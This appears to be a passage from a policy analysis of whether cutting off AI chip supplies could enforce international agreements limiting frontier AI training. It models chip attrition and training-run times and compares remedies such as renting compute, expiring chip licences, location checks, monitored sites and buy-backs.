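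The length of the stockpile part depends on the attrition rate. If a is the share of chips that fail each year and s is the number of stored chips divided by the number installed, it lasts

ln(1 + s) ÷ −ln(1 − a) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Here s is 0.1. The stored chips would cover the losses for two years and four months at an attrition rate of 4 per cent, for one year at 9 per cent and for four months at 25 per cent. These are the rates estimated earlier for a fleet with normal repairs, with only a local repair trade and with almost no repairs.

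The state could also install the stored chips at once and use all 1.1 million. That takes about 100 megawatts of spare power and buildings to match. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows 12. A state without empty buildings would therefore do better to keep the chips as spares, which can go straight into existing servers. The choice makes little difference in the end. If the state installs everything at once, it has these numbers left:

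| Attrition rate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,056,000 | 1,014,000 | 973,000 |
| 9% | 1,001,000 | 911,000 | 829,000 |
| 25% | 825,000 | 619,000 | 464,000 |

If 4 per cent of its chips fail each year, the state still has almost as many working chips three years after the cutoff as it had at the start. Even at 25 per cent a year, it has nearly half.

The decline part needs a target. If N₀ is the number of installed chips at the start and N is the number below which the state can no longer do what the cutoff is meant to prevent, it lasts

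ln(N₀ ÷ N) ÷ −ln(1 − a) years.

If the suppliers want to halve the state's installed stock to 500,000 after an open breach, the whole delay is about 19 years at an attrition rate of 4 per cent, eight and a half at 9 per cent and just under three at 25 per cent. The 44 days of procedure are a small part of each total, so faster decisions can shorten the delay only a little, unless the stock is growing very fast when the breach occurs.

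A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers a standard for judging such numbers. One side, the follower, secretly continues to develop AI during an agreed pause while the leader waits. The leader keeps its lead if it can detect the cheating and respond before the follower catches up. In the model, the time the follower needs to catch up shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, because computing power keeps growing even when everyone complies. A response that is fast enough at the start can therefore be too slow later.

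The 134 days for a hidden breach, about four and a half months, would meet this standard even after two years. But the leader in the model responds by resuming its own development, whereas a cutoff takes effect only after the stockpile runs out and the installed chips wear down. That takes years, and the follower needs only months.

### Can the state still do the forbidden training run?

Most proposed agreements set a ceiling on the size of a training run, so the plainest test of absolute capacity is whether the state can still exceed it. If a long run achieves 40 per cent of an H100's peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, each chip contributes 4 × 10^14. The time for a run is its total FLOP divided by the combined speed of the chips. For 10^26 FLOP on 1 million chips, this gives

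10^26 ÷ (10^6 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days.

The same run would take 10,000 chips about 290 days.

| Size of run | What it corresponds to | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' limit on further training of existing models | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Their ceiling on new models | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
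| 10^25 FLOP | The ceiling in another proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | More than most Claude models of 2026 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | The highest ceiling in that comparison | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

Using all its chips, the state could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than the five days it has to explain itself. It could finish a run at the draft's ceiling in less than an hour, before inspectors were admitted.

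These times are idealised. They are for a single run on all the chips, although a state's chips usually sit in many data centers with slow links between them. They leave out the experiments before the main run, the time lost to failures during it, and the work the chips are already doing for other people. They are also based on chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, but DeepSeek's chips achieved about 30 per cent when they trained DeepSeek-V3. The last two columns also leave out the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. But even if all these problems together made the run ten times as long, 1 million chips would need only a month.

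A state could also start from a finished model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft cannot stop people from using these models, so it limits how much further training the models may receive. A state willing to break that rule could reach the limit with only minutes or hours of computing and then go far beyond it.

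The scale of training is also less of an obstacle than it was. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026), Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute and that much recent progress has come from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic now recommends that regulators lower their threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

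The figure also covers post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the statement really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because small unmonitored clusters may already be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. That is a fair correction, but it barely improves the chance of a cutoff working in time, because even a run ten times larger would take the state's 1 million chips about a month.

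A better objection is that the state may not know how to build such a model with so little computing. McCandlish said Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If the state's methods were two years behind and efficiency improved threefold a year, the state would need nine times as many FLOP for the same result, which its 1 million chips could supply in 26 days.

To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, the state needs about 32,000 chips. Attrition would reduce its 1.1 million chips below that number after about 12 years at a rate of 25 per cent a year, or 37 years at 9 per cent. The rate would not stay constant for that long, since old chips will eventually wear out faster, but the state would also have had more than a decade to improve its training methods. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 320,000 chips, and the state would fall below that number after about four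 years at the higher rate or 13 years at the lower one. A cutoff therefore cannot stop a state with this many chips from completing a run of 10^26 FLOP, and it could stop a run of 10^27 only if the state were slow to begin and made almost no repairs.

A cutoff would work better against a small state. If the state had only 10,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 290 days without failures. Attrition of 9 per cent a year would add only 11 days, and attrition of 25 per cent about 40, but the run is already long enough to give others time to find the site and respond in some other way. A cutoff also prevents the state from buying another 90,000 chips, with which it could finish in a month. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats a similar case as representative of how an agreement could come under strain. In that case, a state outside the agreement that was far behind acquires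 enough chips for a run at the agreed limit and draws roughly level with the leading members. Stopping deliveries would work against that state because it does not have the chips yet.

### How far behind would the state fall?

The cutoff does better if its aim is to reduce the state's relative capacity. After one year, the ratio between the state's stock and everyone else's has changed by a factor of

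(1 − a) ÷ g,

where g is the factor by which the others' stock has grown. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it triples again and the state loses 9 per cent of its chips, the ratio falls to 0.91 ÷ 3, or about 30 per cent of its starting value. If an agreement holds the others' growth to 10 per cent, the ratio falls only to 0.91 ÷ 1.1, or about 83 per cent.

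| Attrition rate | Others triple each year: after 1 year | After 3 years | Others grow 10% a year: after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 32% | 3% | 87% | 66% |
| 9% | 30% | 3% | 83% | 57% |
| 25% | 25% | 2% | 68% | 32% |

A limit that works also weakens the cutoff meant to enforce it, because it slows the growth of the others' chip stocks. With attrition of 9 per cent a year, the cut-off state's stock relative to the others' would halve in seven months if they tripled their stock every year, but in three years and eight months if they grew it by 10 per cent a year. Only the first decline is fast enough to matter in a contest that a few months can decide.

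The attrition rate hardly matters when others grow fast. If they triple their computing power each year, the ratio halves in six to seven months whether the state loses 4 or 25 per cent of its chips a year. If they grow by 10 per cent a year, the ratio takes about five years to halve at 4 per cent attrition and less than two at 25 per cent. Refusing parts and repairs therefore adds little to a cutoff between rivals who are expanding quickly, but a lot to one that enforces a common limit.

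Slow growth would probably be deliberate. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, leaving enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. The cap is meant to stop any member from accumulating chips before it leaves the agreement. It would leave a violator with fewer chips in storage, but the chip stocks of states that kept their promises would also barely grow.

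Those states could respond to a breach by dropping the limit for themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that under some designs a state can abandon an agreement as soon as it detects a defection. They expect a slower response where the chips themselves enforce the rules, because the responding state would first have to learn how to disable the restrictions on its own chips. The defector may already have spent a long time secretly learning to get around them.

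Dropping the limit would not restore fast growth at once. Chipmakers would have to expand production again, and new data centers take four to 12 months to build even at record speed. If the others' stock grew by 10 per cent in the first year after the breach and tripled in the second, while the state lost 9 per cent of its stock each year, the state's ratio to them would be about 25 per cent of its starting value after two years. If their stock had tripled in both years, it would be 9 per cent. Dropping the limit punishes the violator more than the cutoff alone does, but it also puts everyone in the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

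The leading developers may be a more relevant comparison than the whole world. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. If Anthropic's chip supply grew only as fast as its spending, the invented state's ratio to Anthropic would fall to about 23 per cent in a year.

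### What the treaty's drafters say about time

Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the time between the start of an attempt to build superintelligence and its success. They consider the objection that their plan makes this time too short because it lets AI chips continue to exist. They acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might succeed quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. If members instead decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed.

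They still prefer to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI models. They are optimistic that strong verification would be enough, given the political will to enforce the rules. Under their plan, the members would have to notice the attempt and disable the chips, by force if necessary. The plan does not rely on stopping further deliveries. This is consistent with the hypothetical case, in which the violator needs days for a large run but a cutoff would take years to remove its ability to do one.

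The hypothetical case also shows why the absolute number of unmonitored chips can matter. One million H100-equivalents would be about 2 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2026. If the rest of the world's stock tripled in the next year and the state lost 9 per cent of its chips, its share would fall below 1 per cent. The state could still train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Its smaller share would make it a weaker competitor, but would not make the world safer if the danger comes from a single model.

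Breakout time also depends on factors other than chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of open research questions, suggests that states might lengthen it by verifiably dismantling data centers, chips or chip production. But it adds that AI systems able to automate AI research could make breakout very short even with limited computing. States might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, which looks difficult to verify. A cutoff has no effect on models that already exist. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so this worry is no longer remote.

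### Why a slow punishment may not deter

A cutoff that cannot stop a breach could still deter one if a government feared losing future chips enough. The delay before the cutoff takes effect weakens that threat for several reasons.

The state in the example could have its forbidden model within days or weeks, while its loss of computing power would build up over years. If the agreement would have let its stock grow by 10 per cent a year, and its attrition rate is 9 per cent, it would be about 210,000 chips short of the stock it would have had under the agreement after one year, 420,000 after two and almost 1.1 million after five. The five year-end shortfalls add up to 3.2 million chip-years of lost computing. A government that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would count this as 2.3 million. One that gives each year half the weight of the year before, perhaps because it expects to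 lose office or fight a war, would count it as about 380,000, a sixth of the first government's figure.

The state also has time to adapt. It can take the money it would have spent on about 210,000 chips a year, around $6 billion at $30,000 each, and spend it on smugglers, repair firms or its own chip industry. China's experience suggests that such efforts produce far fewer chips than open trade did, but they reduce the loss, and they have longer to work if the loss arrives slowly.

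Meanwhile, the chip companies lose the same $6 billion in sales, starting on the first day. They will ask their governments, which have to keep the cutoff going, to end it. A violator can reasonably hope that they succeed. In 2025 Washington allowed sales of the H20 to China again three months after stopping them. If suppliers relented after two years, and the state could then buy everything it had missed, the patient government's loss would fall by more than three-quarters, from 2.3 million chip-years to about 540,000. That reduction applies even if the suppliers are certain to impose the cutoff in the first place.

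A breach might also bring a gain that no later loss could outweigh. Aarne and Petrie discuss the possibility that an actor could do catastrophic damage or win a decisive advantage by breaking the rules briefly, before others could respond. They point out that if verification works almost in real time, the violator would have to finish the decisive step extremely fast, perhaps within hours. That is a strong reason to doubt that such a plan would work against a quick response, such as switching off the chips or attacking the data center. It is a much weaker reason if the response is a cutoff, because the violator then has years to finish.

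### Why the threat may still count

The best reply is that a cutoff does heavy damage when the state's stock would otherwise have grown fast. If the stock would have tripled in the next year, the cutoff leaves the state with 1 million chips instead of 3.3 million. That first-year loss of 2.3 million is as large as the total loss the patient government would count over five years of 10 per cent growth. Even the impatient government, which gives the first-year loss half its weight, would count a loss of more than a million chips. When growth is this fast, the delay hardly weakens the threat.

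A government can see a chip shortage coming, so the threat can deter it before the shortage begins. Companies that plan data centers years ahead would press their government not to risk the supply, and investors would react the day a cutoff was announced. But these pressures depend on expected growth, so they would be strong at the start of an agreement, when companies still remembered how fast the industry had been expanding, and weaker after several years under a tight production cap.

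Another reply is that training a model takes far fewer chips than deploying it widely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic probably used more than 1 million. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 1 million H100s for less than 1 per cent of a year. A company that trained a dozen such models a year would still have most of its chips left for other work, mainly experiments and answering users' requests.

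Demand from users can also grow very quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the company then agreed to rent one data center and part of another from its competitor xAI. The state in the example would start with about as many chips as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. It could offer a good model to many people but could not meet a surge in demand like that, and its companies would lose customers to foreign rivals whose chip supply was still growing.

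How much this matters depends on what the state wants from the breach. A government hoping to lead the world's AI industry needs more chips every year, so a cutoff would defeat its purpose within a year or two, provided its rivals were still expanding. A government that wants one powerful model for its weapons laboratories or intelligence services needs to run far fewer copies. It could set aside 100,000 chips and, if 9 per cent failed each year, still have 75,000 working three years later.

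## Choosing supply terms that shorten the delay

Suppliers can do little about the chips a state already owns once it has broken an agreement, so they have more influence earlier, while it still wants the next delivery. They can limit how many chips the buyer stores, decide where the chips are kept, or sell chips that need regular approval to keep working. In the hypothetical case of a state with 1 million installed H100-equivalents and 100,000 in storage, nearly all of the delay was the time the chips took to fail. Terms that affect installed chips can therefore shorten the delay by years, much more than terms that only shrink the stockpile or speed up procedures.

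### Smaller deliveries and a ceiling on stored chips

A supplier can shorten the stockpile part of the delay by sending chips every month instead of once a year and holding back the next batch if the buyer has more than an agreed number in storage. At an attrition rate of 9 per cent a year, the 100,000 stored chips in the hypothetical case would cover failures for about a year. If the ceiling were 10,000, the stored chips would last about 40 days. The time until the state's stock had halved would fall from about eight and a half years to just over seven and a half.

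Monthly deliveries also reduce the gain from a well-timed breach. If the agreement lets the state's stock grow by 10 per cent a year, the state needs about 210,000 new chips a year, including replacements. A state that received them all at once could break the agreement the next day with a year's supply, but with monthly deliveries it would have only about 17,000. Suppliers could also pause deliveries as soon as another member files a formal complaint, which would remove most of the 44 days during which deliveries would otherwise continue after an open breach. If the complaint were false, the buyer would lose a few weeks' supply.

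This leaves the buyer with less protection against shortages and factory accidents. The seller has to plan for more shipments and may have to hold the stock itself. Storing the other 90,000 chips, worth $30,000 each, would cost it about $800 million a year if they lost 30 per cent of their value annually, as in the earlier stockpiling example.

None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare lists a ceiling on stored chips as a separate measure. Two of them, including the draft by Scher and colleagues, cap chip production, which limits how many chips anyone can store. The main weakness of a storage ceiling is that it doesn't cover installed chips, and the state in the example has ten times as many installed chips as stored ones.

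### Renting computing power instead of selling chips

A state can lose the computing power it rents abroad within minutes, and the supplier needs no new technology to cut it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 ways of controlling AI chips by how close they are to use, and puts cloud companies' power to suspend customers among those already in wide use.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue for this policy in *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They say selling chips outright reduces the American lead in AI for little benefit.

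Renting costs the buyer more. At October's average of $2.74 an hour, an H100 costs about $24,000 a year to rent, compared with roughly $30,000 to buy, though the rent also covers the building and electricity. The buyer also has to trust a foreign operator with its data. The operator has to pay for the chips and bear the risk that they go out of date. If it shut out a customer with 500,000 H100s and found no other tenant, it would lose about $12 billion a year in rent. In a shortage like 2026's, it could probably rent them out again quickly, but demand might be weaker under an agreement that limited what people could do with the chips.

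A rental cutoff fails if the customer can move to another provider. Ansari notes that customers can go to countries with weaker rules, so the governments that host large data centers would have to act together. The contract must also let the provider end access without notice, so that the customer cannot finish a large training run first. Leasing chips located in the buyer's own country would not help, because the buyer could keep them after a cutoff, as Russia did with leased aircraft.

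American policy is moving the other way. The remote access rule of November 2026 will probably end many large rentals to Chinese companies, which denies them computing power now but leaves less to cut off later. That makes sense for a government that wants to keep China behind, but much less for one that wants to enforce an agreement by threatening a cutoff.

### Licences that expire

The most ambitious option is a chip that works only while it holds a valid licence. The simplest published design is the one that Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, developed from earlier proposals by Aarne, Fist and Withers and by Kulp and colleagues. It works as follows:

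1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to a regulator and asks for a licence.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file that gives the chip's identity number, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. It signs the file with a secret cryptographic key.
3. The owner loads the file onto the chip, which checks that the file is meant for it, that the licence is new and that the signature is genuine. It checks the signature with a matching public key stored in its firmware.
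4. If everything is in order, the chip records the licence as used and adds the cycles to its allowance, which it counts down as it works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence. If it has none, it stops computing.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, roughly a week of work for an H100. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent connection to the regulator. An owner whose chips are cut off from the internet could apply for a new licence by email. The chips stop unless the regulator renews the licence, so it never has to send a stop signal.

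If every chip in the hypothetical case had a licence, the delay would depend mainly on how much running time the regulator had approved in advance. With 30-day licences and 14 days to decide on a response, the last chip would stop 44 days after an open breach. Without licences, suppliers would stop delivering on that same day, but the installed chips would keep running. With weekly licences, the last chip would stop after 21 days. Shorter licences mean more paperwork for the owner and a greater risk that a delay at the regulator stops lawful work.

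The proposals differ in what happens when a licence runs out. According to Ansari, the design by Kulp and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, would let a chip continue at 1 per cent of its normal speed. At that speed, the state's 1.1 million chips would do the work of 11,000 chips at full speed. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 260 days instead of three, but a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would still take less than three days. An agreement with a ceiling that low would need chips that stop completely when their licences run out.

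Even chips that stop completely when their licences expire could finish a forbidden run before then. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests, as future work, licences that permit only approved workloads. A regulator could then refuse to license a forbidden run instead of punishing it afterwards.

### How far anyone has built them

Many of the parts already exist. The H100 checks at startup that its firmware comes from Nvidia, rejects older versions and can report its state to an outside party. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

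Nobody appears to have combined the parts in a chip that regulators could rely on. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept in firmware would take about three months and a sturdier version six months. Two years later, Ansari still classed off-switches and hardware licences as technically plausible ideas with no working prototype.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, CNAS, 2024) estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make such mechanisms secure enough. Ansari adds four years for the new chips to spread widely. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, licences would cover most chips between 2032 and 2034.

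Most of the time goes into security. CNAS warns that today's commercial versions are not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and a state that has broken an agreement would be such an attacker. Petrie's 2025 design would spread thousands of small circuits across each chip, and each circuit would block an essential function unless it had recent approval. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of a chip the size of the H100.

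Ansari thinks designers should aim for chips that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can be made completely tamper-proof. This approach is reasonable for a state that wants to appear compliant, but it does little against one that has openly broken the agreement, since other states would learn nothing new from evidence of tampering.

### Why licences do little about chips already sold

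Petrie's firmware could in principle run on chips already in use, because the H100 seems to have the security features it needs. But the owner has to install it. Chips work well with their existing firmware, and a state that thinks it may one day break an agreement has good reason not to replace it.

Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to update where they can, and otherwise make the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. A supplier government cannot compel owners in another state. The purchase and warranty conditions work only while the owner still wants new chips and repairs, and a cutoff ends both incentives. Owners of smuggled chips have no warranty to lose.

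Adding new hardware to old chips has the same limitation, because someone would have to open the owner's servers to install it. Scher and Thiergart think that in less than two years engineers could design and test a secure processor that monitors an existing chip. They could then add it to chips already in service.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a large share of the world's computing power would therefore remain outside any such scheme for a long transition period. The length of that period depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and every new chip needs a licence, licensed chips make up more than 60 per cent of the stock after one year. If an agreement holds growth to 10 per cent a year and 9 per cent of chips fail each year, licensed chips make up only 17 per cent after one year and 43 per cent after three. Licences would spread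 much faster if suppliers introduced them before an agreement slowed production, but buyers would then have the least reason to accept them.

### Sovereignty, hidden access and security

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's AI industry, and many states will not accept that. Chatham House observes that unpredictable American policy already makes middle powers wary of depending on AI systems they do not control, which is partly why they are trying to build their own.

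One proposed remedy is to require several governments to approve each licence. A violator on the Executive Council could then still use the consensus rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues to block a penalty, but it could not force the other members to renew its licences. However, any member could also refuse to renew a compliant state's licences. A majority rule would protect compliant states better, provided the violator had few allies.

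Another objection is that a licence system could hide secret access to the chips. CNAS argues that licences need neither secret monitoring nor a "back door", since the chip's user makes claims that others can check. Petrie's 2025 design would still require each chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of data with each licence request. Petrie acknowledges that owners of isolated data centers may worry about what else those data contain.

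Nvidia's objection that hackers could exploit any remote control also has merit. Petrie concedes that a flaw in the added circuits could block legitimate use, although chip designers already manage similar risks in other parts of a chip. A seller would also risk losing customers to rivals that offered chips without licences. In December 2024, CNAS proposed offsetting this risk by exempting chips with a defined set of security features from new export restrictions.

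### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check shows whether a chip is where its buyer said it would be. It helps detect violations sooner, especially smuggling, but does not stop the chip from running. In the leading method, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

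*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares timed signals with in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and network mapping. It reports that only timed signals and in-person inspections met its four tests of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The paper still recommends inspections for following up on suspicious results.

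The main attempt to require such checks is the Chip Security Act. Eight lawmakers introduced it in the House in May 2025, and it required makers to include technology that verifies a chip's location (Reuters, 2025). Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, originally planned rules that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version in May 2025.

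The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended bill in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a timed signal or a periodic audit, among other options. As worded, the rule would not apply to chips that stay where they are.

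*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a self-described non-lawyer, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, and that the deadlines grew longer after the first version. The criticism of audits is sound, since inspectors learn less from announced visits, but the Commerce Department could fix this in its rules.

Industry groups oppose the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s.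 The claim that the checks are infeasible looks weak, although nobody has yet run them on millions of chips.

Other critics doubt that a chip's location would reveal much about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it served an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether the requirements would preserve global trust in American technology.

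By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. In November it was one of three chip bills being considered for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add three chip-export bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, but Congress had not yet passed the final text.

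Exporters can adopt verification checks before the law requires them. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several that could be in place within about a year.

### Monitored sites with a power switch

Inspectors can watch chips more closely if all the chips are in a few declared sites. Under the arrangement Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the chips, instruments measure their power use and network traffic, and a verifier reruns some of the declared work to check it. The operator switches off any chips that remain in doubt, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. Seven of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, but only the draft by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored sites.

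Ansari thinks inspections can be used today. They require little of the seller, but the buyer has to move its chips, admit foreign inspectors and risk exposing commercial or military secrets.

Monitoring all of a state's chips mainly speeds up detection, because the state would have to cheat under observation or expel the inspectors, and either would expose the breach. In the hypothetical case this would save 90 days, but the violator would still control the chips' power supply. Outsiders could cut the power only if the chips were in another country, and a state that put its chips there would be about as dependent as one that rents them.

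### Buying back older chips

A supplier could require the buyer to return old chips as a condition of receiving new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison doesn't include this option either. Several proposals include a register that would track each chip from factory to destruction, which would make the requirement easier to enforce.

Exchanging old chips for new ones one-for-one would not shorten the delay, since the buyer would end up with faster chips. The delay shortens only if the buyer gets back less computing power than it returns. How much a buy-back could remove depends on the age of the stock. If a state's stock has grown 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 5 per cent of it, but after several years of 10 per cent annual growth, they make up more than half.

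Buying old chips could be expensive. Even at the lowest 2026 rent, an A100 in constant use earns about $5,400 a year after running costs, and its owner would want compensation for every year it might still work. A government that fears a cutoff would ask for even more, because a cutoff would make its old chips more valuable. The states most likely to break an agreement would therefore be the least willing to sell.

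A better use of buy-backs may be to replace unlicensed chips with licensed ones. An owner who would never install a restrictive update might accept a faster chip that comes with a licence. This would speed up the slow spread of licences under an agreement, but it would also give the buyer more computing power until the licences are needed.

### The options compared

| Supply term | Part of the delay it shortens | Cost to the buyer | Cost to the seller | Main weakness | Usable in late 2026? |
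|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small deliveries and a storage ceiling | Stockpile, and the grace period if complaints pause deliveries | Fewer spares in a shortage | More shipments, and stock to hold | Ignores installed chips | Yes |
| Renting | Decline, for the rented share | Higher price, and data held abroad | Pays for the chips and may lose the rent | Host governments must act together | Yes |
| Renewable licences | Decline | Needs foreign approval to keep running | Years of design work, and lost customers | Misses chips already sold | No |
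| Location checks | Detection | Small | Small, apart from any loss of trust | Stops no chips | Prototypes only |
| Monitored sites | Detection | Moving chips and admitting inspectors | Small | The host can expel inspectors | Yes |
| Buy-back | Decline, if less computing comes back | Gives up reserve chips | The price of the old chips | Least attractive to likely violators | Yes, but untried |

### The hypothetical case with better terms

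Suppose the state rents half of its 1 million working chips in other countries, leaving 500,000 at home, and a ceiling limits its stored chips to 10,000. It then breaks the agreement, and the foreign operators end its access on the day deliveries stop. The table assumes that the state installs its stored chips at once, that attrition is 9 per cent a year and that, as in the original case, the agreement would have let the state's computing power grow by 10 per cent a year.

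| Terms | Lost on the first day | Left after one year | Shortfall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | None | 1,001,000 | 209,000 (17%) |
| Storage ceiling only | None | 919,000 | 192,000 (17%) |
| Half rented only | 500,000 | 546,000 | 664,000 (55%) |
| Half rented and a storage ceiling | 500,000 | 464,000 | 647,000 (58%) |

With both terms, the first-year loss is about three times as large as in the original case, almost entirely because of renting. The ceiling slightly reduces the shortfall in chips, because the state would have had fewer to begin with, but it leaves the state with 82,000 fewer chips after a year.

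Renting makes the largest proportional difference to a government that cares little about the distant future. Over five years, the impatient government in the earlier example, which gives each year half the weight of the year before, would count a loss of about 750,000 chip-years instead of 380,000. Renting therefore roughly doubles the loss for the government that the original cutoff was least likely to deter. The patient government, which discounts each year by 10 per cent, would count a loss of about 3.6 million chip-years instead of 2.3 million.

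The terms make less difference when the industry is growing fast. If the state's computing power would otherwise have tripled in a year, the cutoff alone would leave it 70 per cent below that level after one year, and the better terms would increase the shortfall to 85 per cent.

These terms also do little to prevent a forbidden training run. With 510,000 chips at home, the state could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days instead of three. The run would take more than 90 days only if the state kept fewer than 32,000 chips at home and rented about 97 per cent of its computing abroad. A large state probably wouldn't agree to that, though a small one with no data centers of its own might.

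### When the buyer refuses

A state that can make its own chips, or that distrusts its suppliers, will probably refuse most of these terms. Other states then need to detect a breach earlier and prepare penalties that take effect immediately.

A large run can take only days, so inspectors would have to find preparations, such as chips missing from the register, before it began. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Both have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claims, including those about AI models and chip production. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers. But whistleblower programmes and interviews are weakest at small sites, where satellites also fail, because fewer people there might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors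 need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. That is a good reason to spend heavily on the initial search.

Members can also agree on penalties in advance, so that a finding of breach triggers them without further negotiation. The obvious first penalty is to end the violator's access to foreign data centers, even if it rents only a little capacity there. Chatham House recommends that governments also control who may use advanced AI models and on what scale, which would let them cut off a violator's companies the same day. That would do much more harm to a state whose businesses rely on foreign models than to one with good models of its own.

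A deposit would work on any state that agreed to pay one. If the state in the original case had deposited $6 billion abroad when it joined and forfeited the money when found in breach, the loss would cancel out its first-year savings from not buying chips.

A government that wants only one model could still finish it before a supply cutoff had much effect, unless other states stopped its installed chips from running. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows them to do this, by force if necessary.
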